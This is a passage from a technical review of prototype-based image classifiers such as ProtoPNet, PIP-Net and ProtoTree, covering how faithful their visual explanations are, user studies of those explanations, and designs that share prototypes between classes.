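| VGG-16, up to the fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19, up to the fifth pooling layer | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt, up to the third stage | 100 | 81.8 |

The version with the smallest regions in the table, about 70 by 70 pixels, is 6.5 points less accurate than the best version. Some of that difference may come from the depth and type of the backbone, which also vary between the rows. The paper presents PixPNet as the only network of its kind that "truly learns and localizes to prototypical object parts". This description fits the first two rows fairly well, but not the last, where the exact region for every match is the whole photograph.

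### A box in the wrong place

The second assumption, that the grid keeps the layout of the photograph, can also fail. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with a two-layer network small enough to check by hand. Each layer has one 3 by 3 filter with a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The filter gives each position the value diagonally above and to the left of it, which moves the image down and to the right. The second layer also skips every other position.

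If the input is a 3 by 3 image in which only the top left pixel is on, the output is a 2 by 2 grid in which only the bottom right value is on. Enlarging the grid marks the bottom right of the image, although the top left pixel alone produced the response. The exact receptive field of that output value contains all nine pixels, so PixPNet's mapping would mark the whole image, including the top left pixel, without showing which pixel produced the response.

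No one would train such a network, and the proof does not show how often the problem occurs in practice. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a trained ProtoPNet. Some horse photographs in the data had a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. For one "horse" prototype, ProtoPNet's heat map covered that corner broadly, so it was unclear whether the grass or the watermark had produced the match.

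### Tracing the score back through the network

The method that Gautam and colleagues propose, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), starts from the similarity score instead of the activation map. It passes the score backwards through the backbone, layer by layer, and divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the share that has reached unit $j$, $z_j$ is the unit's total input, and $z_{ij}$ is the part of that input that came from unit $i$. If a unit with a share of 5 received 6 from one unit and 4 from another, those two units get shares of 3 and 2. The layer that computes similarity has a special rule. At the end, every pixel has a share of the score. In the horse photograph, the watermark text received the high values.

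Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested such displays on many photographs. They blackened the pixels that a display ranked highest, up to 2 percent of the image, and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the matched position. A good display should leave little. The table gives the average fraction that remained for test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone:

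| Network and photographs | Enlarged activation map | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The usual display did little better than random pixels for ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet on cropped bird images, it was clearly better than random and not far behind PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping helps because the bird then fills more of the image, so the display is more likely to fall on it.

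Some displayed patches lay almost entirely on the background, with less than 5 percent of the patch on the bird. With the usual display, this was true of 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of its matches in test photographs. With PRP, both figures were 0.5 percent. A person who saw only the usual boxes would wrongly conclude that ProtoTree classifies birds largely by branches and sky. For ProtoPNet with the same type of backbone, the share of background matches was 8.8 percent with the usual display and 8.0 percent with PRP. The high background shares therefore apply to ProtoTree on uncropped photographs, not to part-prototype networks in general.

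The deletion test also gives a rough idea of how much of the receptive field matters. When PRP chose the pixels, deleting less than 2 percent of the image removed over 80 percent of a prototype's score in a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50. With VGG-19, it took about 7 percent, even though VGG-19 has a smaller receptive field. However, removing a few pixels can destroy a match that also depends on many others, so these percentages do not mean that the rest of the image is irrelevant.

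*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports a less favourable result for PRP. Its test works in the opposite direction, starting with random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in the order a display ranks them. A high value means the similarity score recovers quickly. With part of a ResNet-18 as the backbone, PRP scored 0.95, the enlarged activation map 0.88 and PixPNet's own mapping 0.98. With part of a ResNet-50, PRP came last at 0.34, behind the activation map at 0.42 and PixPNet's mapping at 0.58. Perhaps PRP is better at finding pixels that are necessary for a match than at finding a set that is sufficient for one. But the two papers also used different networks, and the second test comes from the developers of a competing method.

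PRP does not alter the network, so it does not reduce its accuracy, but it needs a backward pass through the backbone for every prototype shown. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), an earlier and longer version of their paper, Xu-Darme and colleagues found one PRP pass about 1.4 times slower than SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad, a simpler method, averaged the score's sensitivity to each pixel over ten noisy copies of the image. It did better than the enlarged activation map in every deletion test, though usually not as well as PRP.

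### Dividing the distance among pixels with Shapley values

Wolf and colleagues require a display to satisfy formal axioms as well as do well on deletion tests. ProtoPNet's box violates at least three of these axioms: the pixel values should add up to the quantity being explained, a pixel with no influence should get zero, and a pixel with influence should get a nonzero value. The enlarged map violates the first two, and the cut at the 95th percentile violates the third.

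Shapley values, which come from game theory, satisfy all the axioms. They treat the pixels as players who jointly produce a result. The value of pixel $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the pixels could be revealed:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\Big(\hat f(S\cup\{i\})-\hat f(S)\Big)$$

$P$ is the set of all pixels, and $\hat f(S)$ is the network's output when every pixel outside $S$ is set to a neutral baseline value. Suppose an image has only two regions, an eye and a beak, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with the eye, 2 with the beak and 5 with both. The eye raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 2. The beak raises the output by 2 or 4, so its value is 3. The two values add up to 5, the output with both regions, even though the regions' separate effects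 add up to only 3.

Exact values would require an output for every subset of pixels, which is impossible for a photograph. ProtoPFaith, the method of Wolf and colleagues, approximates each pixel's contribution to the squared distance between the prototype and its closest latent patch. It converts the trained network into a version that processes averages and variances instead of single numbers. A single pass through this version estimates one pixel's average contribution to subsets of one size, and the method averages these estimates over the sizes.

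Wolf and colleagues also have to change the network. They drop the logarithm from the similarity score, so that the last layer adds up distances directly, and use a simpler bounded function at the end of the backbone. An existing ProtoPNet therefore cannot keep its original scoring. The guarantee holds only for exact Shapley values, and ProtoPFaith approximates them, partly by assuming that the network's internal signals vary independently. The result also depends on the chosen baseline.

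To test the method, Wolf and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's source photograph, where the distance to the prototype starts at zero. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, the distance grew more than a thousand times as much with ProtoPFaith's ranking as with ProtoPNet's. This is a far larger gap than Xu-Darme and colleagues found between PRP and the usual display. One likely reason is that Xu-Darme and colleagues measured ProtoPNet's similarity score, which is extremely steep near zero distance. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, increasing the squared distance from 0 to 0.0004 lowers the score from 9.2 to 7.6, so even a poor choice of pixels produces a visible drop.

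ProtoPFaith's more faithful maps are harder to read. Most of its bird prototypes cover the head and body together with large areas of background, so no small patch can be cropped out as a part. In the X-rays, where ProtoPNet placed almost all its prototypes outside the body, ProtoPFaith marked parts of the lungs but also the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues accept this trade-off and leave displays that are both faithful and easy to understand to future work. Their maps also cast doubt on the name "part prototype", since a vector from one grid position can evidently summarise most of a bird.

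### Where the evidence lies and what it consists of

ProtoPNet's scores and weights are part of the model's own computation, but the box usually drawn on the image, PRP and ProtoPFaith are all post hoc explanations and can be wrong. PixPNet's regions follow directly from its architecture, but they show only which pixels could have affected the match.

Elhadri and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to 2025, still list misalignment between the image and the displayed prototype as an open problem, especially in medical applications. They also point out that a rectangle often contains several things. In a study of house prices, for example, ProtoPNet's patches covered several elements of a neighbourhood, so it was unclear which features led to the prediction.

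Even a perfect map of the relevant pixels would not show which of their properties matched, as with ProtoFlow's blue jay. The woodpecker's red colour, the outline of its head and the texture of its feathers all occupy the same pixels. The recent model LucidPPN separates the contribution of colour, but Elhadri and colleagues note that shape and texture remain unexplained. A more direct approach is to change one property, such as the colour of the whole photograph, and record how the similarity score changes. Xu-Darme and colleagues observe that this works even when the location of the matched patch is unknown.

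## Whether the network's similarity matches a person's

The central claim of ProtoPNet's explanation is that the matched patch looks like the prototype, wherever it is in the image. The network computes a distance in latent space, whereas a reader compares two pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that the explanation works only if two patches are close in latent space if and only if they look similar to a person.

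They argue that when people explain a classification to each other, "this looks like that" is informative if both find the two things alike for the same reasons. To find out why ProtoPNet scores two things as similar, a reader would have to interpret its latent patches, which come from an ordinary convolutional backbone and have no readable meaning.

The network's similarity can differ from a person's in two ways. It can give a high similarity score to patches that look different, which makes the explanation appear absurd, so the reader at least notices. It can also give very different scores to patches that look the same. In that case it is responding to something the reader cannot see, and the explanation may still look sensible.

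Requiring the network's similarity scores to match a person's judgement is too strict in one respect, because even two people would disagree about some pairs of patches. How often the scores differ from people's judgements, and on what kind of image, matters more. The requirement is also too lenient, because the score and the judgement can match for different reasons. A network might match two red heads by the texture of their feathers while a reader thinks of the colour. The heads score as similar and the reader agrees, so the requirement is met, but the reader would wrongly expect a brown head with the same feathers to score low.

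### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues first looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people do not see as similar. They took a photograph of a bird that ProtoPNet classified correctly and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head that matched the bird's head. They searched for small changes to the photograph's pixels that would raise the prototype's similarity at another place, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people can hardly see.

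In the published examples, the altered photograph looks the same as the original, but the network matches a head prototype to the stomach. The similarity scores there are above 4, very high for these networks, and the predicted species is still correct.

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how often this works by trying the five best-matching prototypes on each of 200 correctly classified photographs, counting a success if at least one of the five moved. They succeeded on 99.5 percent of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0 percent with a ResNet-34.

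Noise like this has to be crafted deliberately, and ordinary image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to such noise too. When Hoffmann and colleagues aimed noise of the same strength at the predicted species instead, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero. The prototype layer inherits this weakness from its backbone. Still, the original test shows that a correct prediction does not guarantee a sensible explanation, so someone who monitored only the predictions would not notice the attack.

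The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images. It reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0 percent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 percent for ResNet-34. Few users would accept this partial defence against a deliberate attack, because it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 points, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for ResNet-34.

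### Compressed and uncompressed copies of the same bird

In the second test, Hoffmann and colleagues looked for patches that people find similar but the network scores as dissimilar. They applied strong JPEG compression to all photographs of 100 bird species, chosen at random from the 200, and left the other photographs unchanged. After training ProtoPNet on both groups, they gave it two copies of a test photograph of a species from the compressed group, one compressed and one not.

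The copies look almost identical to a person, but the score of the best-matching prototype was much lower for the uncompressed copy. The order of the prototypes also changed, so the network was not simply scoring everything lower. Accuracy shows how much the network had come to depend on the compression. All figures are percentages:

| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training, same compression in the test | Half the species compressed in training, no compression in the test | Random compression in training, none in the test | Ordinary training and test |
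|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

The photographs of the 100 untouched species are the same in the first two columns, so the entire drop comes from the other half of the test set, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. The network had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of certain species. This would also explain why it outperformed an ordinarily trained network when the photographs were compressed, since the artefacts alone rule out half of the species.

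ProtoPNet's explanation gives a reader no reason to suspect that the score depends on compression, because it shows a bird's head beside another head of the same species, with a high score. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately built this flaw into the data, but something similar can happen whenever the images of different classes come from different sources. They are particularly concerned about medical images, where people are much worse at spotting an odd match than they are with birds.

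Compressing a random half of the images during training made the scores much steadier but did not solve the problem completely. Hoffmann and colleagues write that both of their countermeasures reduce accuracy, though with random compression it changed by only +0.6 to −1.9 points compared with ordinary training. Random compression also requires someone to anticipate the distortion.

### Recognising birds by patches of cars

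If a match depended on what the prototype's picture shows, replacing the pictures with unrelated ones should ruin the classifier. Baniecki and Biecek tried this in *Birds look like cars* (2025) with ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of small squares. A prototype consists of up to four squares, and its similarity score is the sum of their cosine similarities, so the maximum is 4.

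Baniecki and Biecek trained the network on CUB-200-2011. They then replaced every prototype with the most similar patch they could find in photographs of cars, and adjusted the trained network to the new prototypes. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that are not in the dataset. They also trained networks that used car photographs in the projection step from the start. The table gives the accuracy on birds in percent:

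| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Replaced with other birds | Replaced with cars | Cars used in projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 77.1 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 74.5 |

The best network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy when its prototypes became pieces of cars, but the smallest lost 6.7. The best network also did just as well with cars as with unfamiliar birds. Simply projecting the prototypes onto cars during training reduced accuracy far more, which Baniecki and Biecek suggest may be why nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

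Pictures of cars cannot show the parts the network uses to tell bird species apart, because cars have no beaks or wings. The last layer only needs scores that differ between species, and almost any set of reference points can produce them. There was an early sign of this in the 2018 autoencoder, whose decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images when it was trained without its interpretability terms. In ProtoViT every prototype is a real photograph, but this doesn't ensure that the network's similarity matches a person's.

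The experiment does not separate two possible causes. The car patches may lie so close to the original prototypes that the scores barely changed, which would mean that a black wing and a black car door are nearly the same in the latent space. Or the scores may have changed a great deal, and the adjusted last layer learned to use the new ones. Baniecki and Biecek call for work that separates the two influences. A useful comparison would be to replace the prototypes with random vectors and adjust the last layer in the same way.

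ProtoPNet projects each prototype only onto patches from its own species. This determines which pictures a reader sees, but it does not make the visible content of those pictures the reason for a score. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the displayed parts mean anything.

Some of the matches between birds and cars look reasonable. One prediction relies on the similarity between a bird's eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4, and others pair blue plumage with blue paintwork. Baniecki and Biecek warn that such interpretations are guesses, and that people who expect a resemblance tend to find one. They also show that someone who controls the training of a medical prototype network can make it change its diagnosis in response to a signal, without the cause showing in its explanation.

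### Whether the explanations help people catch errors

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use such explanations to judge a prediction. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain a prediction with a heat map, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM computes the map after training, while BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions and shows where that evidence lies.

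In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four different species and picked the correct one, so guessing would give 25 percent. The participants never saw the names of the species, which prevented them from relying on what they knew about birds. These are the results for bird photographs in percent, with the last column limited to photographs that the network had classified correctly:

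| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They told right predictions from wrong ones slightly better with ProtoPNet's explanations than with the others, but the practical benefit is small. If a network is right 80 percent of the time and a user believes its predictions at ProtoPNet's rates, 84.5 percent of the predictions the user believes are correct, compared with 80 percent for a user who believes everything. Seventy percent of the predictions the user rejects are also correct.

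In the second task, participants did better with Grad-CAM, a post hoc method, than with either prototype network, so built-in explanations were evidently not easier for them to use. The comparison is not entirely fair to ProtoPNet, because after pilot studies Kim and colleagues simplified its explanations and left out the scores and weights. Even then, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the Grad-CAM studies. For ProtoTree, whose tree has up to ten steps, the researchers showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two.

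The participants still valued explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percent more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 percent more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. People may therefore accept a less accurate model to get explanations that do little to help them catch its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had participants rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between the scores and the ratings for ProtoPNet too.

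The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Kim and colleagues treat a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, probably because they numbered the prototypes from most to least similar. If so, −0.52 suggests agreement. The p-values they report (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with about ten data points, too few to detect even a fairly strong relationship. Elhadri and colleagues cite the study as revealing a "clear misalignment" between people and part-prototype models in general. The study supports that claim for ProtoTree but does not settle it for ProtoPNet.

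### Whether people see the resemblance

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that the rectangles in the earlier study could mislead. They asked simpler questions, outlined the strongest part of each activation map instead of drawing a box, and tested six networks on birds, cars and a set of cats and dogs. Their participants also came from Mechanical Turk and had to pass a qualification test. The study had three parts:

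- **Prototypes.** Participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype marks a relevant, identifying part of the subject and nothing else.
- **Matches.** Participants saw two pairs of images, each with a prototype and the region it matched. They chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer, or both or neither.
- **Decisions.** Participants saw the ten best-matching prototypes for an image, each with a confidence value and the number of its class, and guessed which class the network had predicted.

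The table shows how often, in percent, participants accepted a network's prototypes and matches and correctly guessed its decision. The guessing task does not suit ProtoTree, whose decisions follow a tree.

| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match judged similar | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
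| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

For every network, participants accepted fewer than half of the matches, even though Davoodi and colleagues had chosen the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction. Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but found only 43 percent of its matches similar, so clear prototypes are a poor guide to how good a network's explanations will be on new images.

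The figures for matches are based on 1,984 comparisons, far more than the ten or so points behind the earlier ProtoPNet result, but they probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because a fair match can look poor beside a very good one. The outlined region also comes from the activation map, which can mark the wrong place, so some failures may be due to the display rather than the network's similarity. It would help to know how often participants accept two patches that a bird expert has paired.

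The high scores in the third part are compatible with the low ones in the second because each prototype came with its class number, so a participant could look for the number that appeared most often and with the most confidence, without looking at the birds. The task shows that people can follow how the last layer adds up evidence. ProtoPool did worst because its prototypes belong to several classes. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten best prototypes alone lead to the network's actual decision. On the bird photographs, 12 percent of ProtoPool's decisions met that condition.

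Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the matches are poor because training rewards the network for separating the classes, which does not require prototypes to resemble the regions they match. A network classifies an image correctly as long as the image lies closer to the right class's prototypes than to the others, even if it is far from all of them. When the team trained TesNet on the seven classes of cats and dogs with one prototype per class, it reached about 88 percent accuracy, but its prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

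### Measuring what a match responds to

One reply to these findings is to leave the network's similarity as it is and tell the reader what it consists of. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, change one property of a photograph at a time and record how far the similarity score falls. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or contrast, warp the shapes along a wave, or smooth away the texture. If $g$ is the original score and $\hat g$ the score of the changed photograph at the same position, the importance of that property for this match is

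$$\phi_{\text{local}}=g-\hat g$$

A prototype's overall importance score for a property is an average over all training photographs, weighted by how well the prototype matches each one:

$$\phi_{\text{global}}=\frac{\sum_k g_k\,\phi_{\text{local},k}}{\sum_k g_k}$$

Suppose a prototype scores 4 on one photograph and 1 on another, and changing the hue lowers these scores by 1.0 and 0.1. The overall score for hue, weighted by the original scores, is $(4\times1.0+1\times0.1)/5=0.82$. A plain average would give 0.55, because it weights both photographs equally even though the prototype is clearly present in the first and barely present in the second.

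For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, saturation and contrast usually mattered little, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Some results contradict what a person would guess. One prototype shows red webbed feet, and its score depended mainly on colour and hardly on shape. Another shows a bird with a red eye, but colour had little effect on its score. Nauta and colleagues checked both against the best-matching photographs of other species. The first prototype matched red feet of various kinds, and the second matched dark and light stripes around the eye.

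This addresses the weakness in the "if and only if" condition, since it tests the reasons for a match and not only whether people agree with it. It also works on any prototype network without retraining. Of the replies considered here, it comes closest to explaining why two patches match, but only in terms of the five properties it tests. For example, it would not have revealed a dependence on JPEG compression unless someone had added compression to the list.

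The importance scores do not fully separate the properties, because smoothing the texture can also soften outlines. ProtoPNet's similarity curve is also steepest for very close matches, so a high score may reflect a close match more than an important property. It is therefore safer to compare properties within one match than across several. Nauta and colleagues report that the overall scores do not differ significantly between training and test photographs, but their very small p-values would normally indicate a significant difference.

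### Showing several examples of one prototype

An easier way to help the reader is to show more pictures. Ma, Zhao and colleagues, including two of ProtoPNet's developers, Chen and Rudin, propose this in *This Looks Like Those*. Their method, ProtoConcepts, changes the prototype layer so that each prototype corresponds to several training patches instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but show different parts of different birds, the reader can infer that the prototype stands for the colour. Ma and colleagues report that the change works with many existing prototype networks and that accuracy remains comparable.

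The extra examples in ProtoConcepts make the network's similarity easier to guess, but they do not make it more like a person's. They narrow down the possible meanings, and a set of patches with nothing visible in common would be a sign that the prototype has no clear meaning. The reader still has to infer the concept, as Elhadri and colleagues point out, and several patches often share more than one property. If every patch shows a blue wing, the reader cannot tell whether colour or shape matters. ProtoConcepts also displays only what people can see, so it does not protect against hidden cues such as compression.

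### Training the network to ignore what people ignore

*PIP-Net* (2023) changes the similarity itself. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the network's similarity and a person's to the assumption that images of the same class contain the same parts. They illustrate the problem with clip art of two children who are happy when there is a sun or a dog in the picture. ProtoPNet's training pulls all the happy pictures towards the same prototypes, so the network could learn one prototype for both suns and dogs. That prototype would classify the pictures perfectly, but a person would not understand why the network treats a sun and a dog as similar.

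PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes before it learns the classes. Its backbone outputs a grid with $D$ numbers at each position, one for each possible prototype. A softmax turns the numbers at each position into probabilities that add up to 1, which pushes every latent patch towards a single prototype. The network has no separate prototype vectors to compare the patches with, and no projection step.

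In the first stage of training, the network receives two altered versions of each image. The alterations are ones that people would disregard, and the alignment loss rewards the network for assigning the same prototype to corresponding patches:

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(\mathbf z'_{h,w}\cdot\mathbf z''_{h,w}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf z'_{h,w}$ and $\mathbf z''_{h,w}$ are the probabilities at one position of the $H$ by $W$ grid in the two versions. With three prototypes, probabilities of $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$ have an inner product of 0.74 and add 0.30 to the sum. Even if both versions give $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, they add 0.69 because the patch is split between two prototypes. The loss reaches zero only when both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

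The network could also reach zero by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents this by requiring each prototype to appear somewhere in each minibatch of $B$ images:

$$L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_{b,d}\Big)+\epsilon\Big)$$

The presence score $p_{b,d}$ is the highest probability of prototype $d$ anywhere in image $b$. If a prototype's presence scores total 0.01 over the minibatch, the prototype adds about 4.6 to the sum. A total of 1 adds 0.27, and a total of 5 adds almost nothing. The sum therefore doesn't limit how often common prototypes, such as sky, can appear.

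The second stage adds the classes. The last layer multiplies the presence scores by weights and sums them for each class, much as in ProtoPNet. No weight can be negative, however, so finding a part can never count against a class. Training also pushes most weights to zero. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the weights become zero, and one of their example explanations uses only three prototypes for the correct class.

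The PIP-Net paper also reports that the network's prototypes correspond well to object parts that people had marked in the images, and concludes that the network closes the "semantic gap". It measures this correspondence by purity, the share of a prototype's patches that overlap with the same marked part. A prototype that mixes suns and dogs would have low purity. But a prototype that responds only to heads is perfectly pure whether it detects them by colour, shape or compression artefacts, so purity alone cannot show that the network's similarity matches a person's.

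The alignment loss also addresses only half of the condition that Hoffmann and colleagues set out. It trains the network to assign patches that look the same to people to the same prototype, at least for the alterations used in training, but it has no term that separates patches that look different. A network that assigned every sun and every dog to one prototype would incur no alignment loss. Learning the prototypes without class labels removes the main incentive to group such different patches together, and the second loss encourages the network to use all its prototypes, but neither guarantees that each prototype contains only patches that look alike.

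Later results with PIP-Net are mixed. Elhadri and colleagues applied it to X-rays of fractures and found that its prototypes correspond to types that doctors recognise. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, states that users often find prototypes without a clear concept. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce PIP-Net's reported ability to abstain on unfamiliar images. Their networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays accepted about 65 percent of bird photographs as familiar, although a person would see no resemblance. PIP-Net's similarity probably matches a person's more closely than that of the other designs here, but the two still differ.

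### Separating colour from everything else

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2024) builds one of the distinctions measured by the 2020 image changes into the network, with separate prototypes for colour and for all other visual features. Its explanation can therefore show how much of a match comes from colour. It also ties each prototype to a particular part of the object, so a reader can compare the bellies of two species directly and see, for instance, that they differ mainly in colour.

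For the red head matched by its feathers, the explanation would attribute little of the match to colour, which would correct the reader's mistake. The separation also shows when colour is irrelevant to a whole task, such as identifying car models. In a user study, participants given LucidPPN's explanations identified the correct class more accurately than those given PIP-Net's. This suggests that the explanations are useful, although people can pick the right class without agreeing with the network about each match.

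LucidPPN settles the question for colour only, since shape and texture still share a prototype, and so would an invisible cue such as compression.

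## Sharing, ordering and limiting prototypes

ProtoPNet compares every bird photograph with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, and many of them are redundant. Elhadri and colleagues attribute the redundancy to the fixed number of prototypes per class, since some parts distinguish a group of classes rather than a single class. If twelve species have a hooked bill, for example, ProtoPNet has to learn the bill separately for each of them. Prototypes of the same species can also duplicate each other, like the three that matched the cardinal's head.

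Three designs from 2021 and 2022 use fewer prototypes and change how the network combines the evidence.

### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare (2021) starts with a trained ProtoPNet and merges its prototypes in repeated rounds, so that classes share them. Suppose two gull species have nearly identical prototypes of a yellow bill. One merged prototype, with a weight for each species, can replace both. A reader then has one fewer picture to study and can see that the gulls have the bill in common.

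However, the network loses the small difference between the two original similarity scores. If the merged prototype has the same weight for both gulls, a match adds the same number of points to each, and the network can distinguish them only by their other prototypes.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies on the birds of 74.7 percent for ProtoPShare and 79.2 percent for ProtoPNet. On Stanford Cars, the figures are 86.4 and 86.1 percent. Merging may therefore reduce accuracy mainly where classes differ in small details, but the comparison is rough because some of the figures come from earlier publications with other backbones. ProtoPNet's 79.2 percent, for instance, is identical to its 2019 result with ResNet-34, whereas the baseline in the same table is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

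### Drawing on a common pool

ProtoPool (2022) learns during training which classes share a prototype. All prototypes belong to a common pool, and each class has a fixed number of slots to fill from it. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how this works. Each slot $l$ has a probability $q_{l,i}$ for every prototype $i$ in the pool, and its score is the average of the similarity scores $g_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

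$$g_l=\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_{l,i}\,g_i$$

Early in training, a slot might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three prototypes that score 3, 1 and 0 on a photograph, which gives the slot a score of 1.8. Training adds random noise to these probabilities and gradually reduces the noise until one probability is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. If the slot settles on the first prototype, its score becomes 3, and a reader needs to look at only one picture for that slot. An extra loss term keeps two slots of the same class from settling on the same prototype. The prototypes are then projected onto training patches, as in ProtoPNet.

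ProtoPool also subtracts the average of each activation map from its maximum, to favour prototypes that match one particular place. A prototype that scores 4 on one patch and almost 0 elsewhere keeps a score of nearly 4, while one that scores 4 everywhere gets 0.

Schlinge and colleagues used 205 prototypes for the birds. If each species had ten slots, each prototype would be shared by about ten species on average. Sharing makes the model much smaller, but a match no longer identifies a single species, which made ProtoPool's decisions the hardest to guess in the user study by Davoodi and colleagues.

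It is difficult to say how sharing affects accuracy. On the birds, ProtoPool reached 67.3 percent in the experiments of Schlinge and colleagues and 80.8 percent in those of Sacha and colleagues, while Carretero and colleagues list 85.5 percent. This 18-point spread for one design is larger than most differences between designs.

### Following a path through a tree

ProtoTree (2021) replaces the weighted sum with a binary tree. Each branching point tests whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the result determines which branch to follow. The leaf at the end of the path determines the class.

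A tree that distinguishes 200 species needs at least 200 leaves, and a binary tree with 200 leaves has 199 tests. If the tree is well balanced, a photograph goes through only seven or eight of them, though ProtoTree's paths have up to ten steps. The explanation is about as long as ProtoPNet's list for a single species, but the reader doesn't have to compare it with a second species' list.

However, a path can consist largely of prototypes that the photograph lacks. A photograph might reach the leaf for a sparrow because the bird has no red head, hooked bill or webbed feet. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this negative reasoning in ProtoPNet.

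Mistakes also matter more in a tree than in a weighted sum, where a strong match can make up for a poor one elsewhere. If each of the eight tests along a path is right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole path is right only 85 percent of the time. This difference may help explain why ProtoTree lost more accuracy than the other networks when Sacha and colleagues altered pixels outside the displayed boxes.

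Carretero and colleagues list an accuracy of 82.2 percent for ProtoTree on the birds, 3 points higher than ProtoPNet. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, however, ProtoTree reached only 58.9 percent, against 77.4 for ProtoPNet, and on 102 kinds of flower it reached 17.5 percent, against 92.1. Other researchers have seen the same weakness on these two datasets. The gap on flowers is so large that training probably failed, so the result is little evidence about trees in general.

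### What a reader has to inspect

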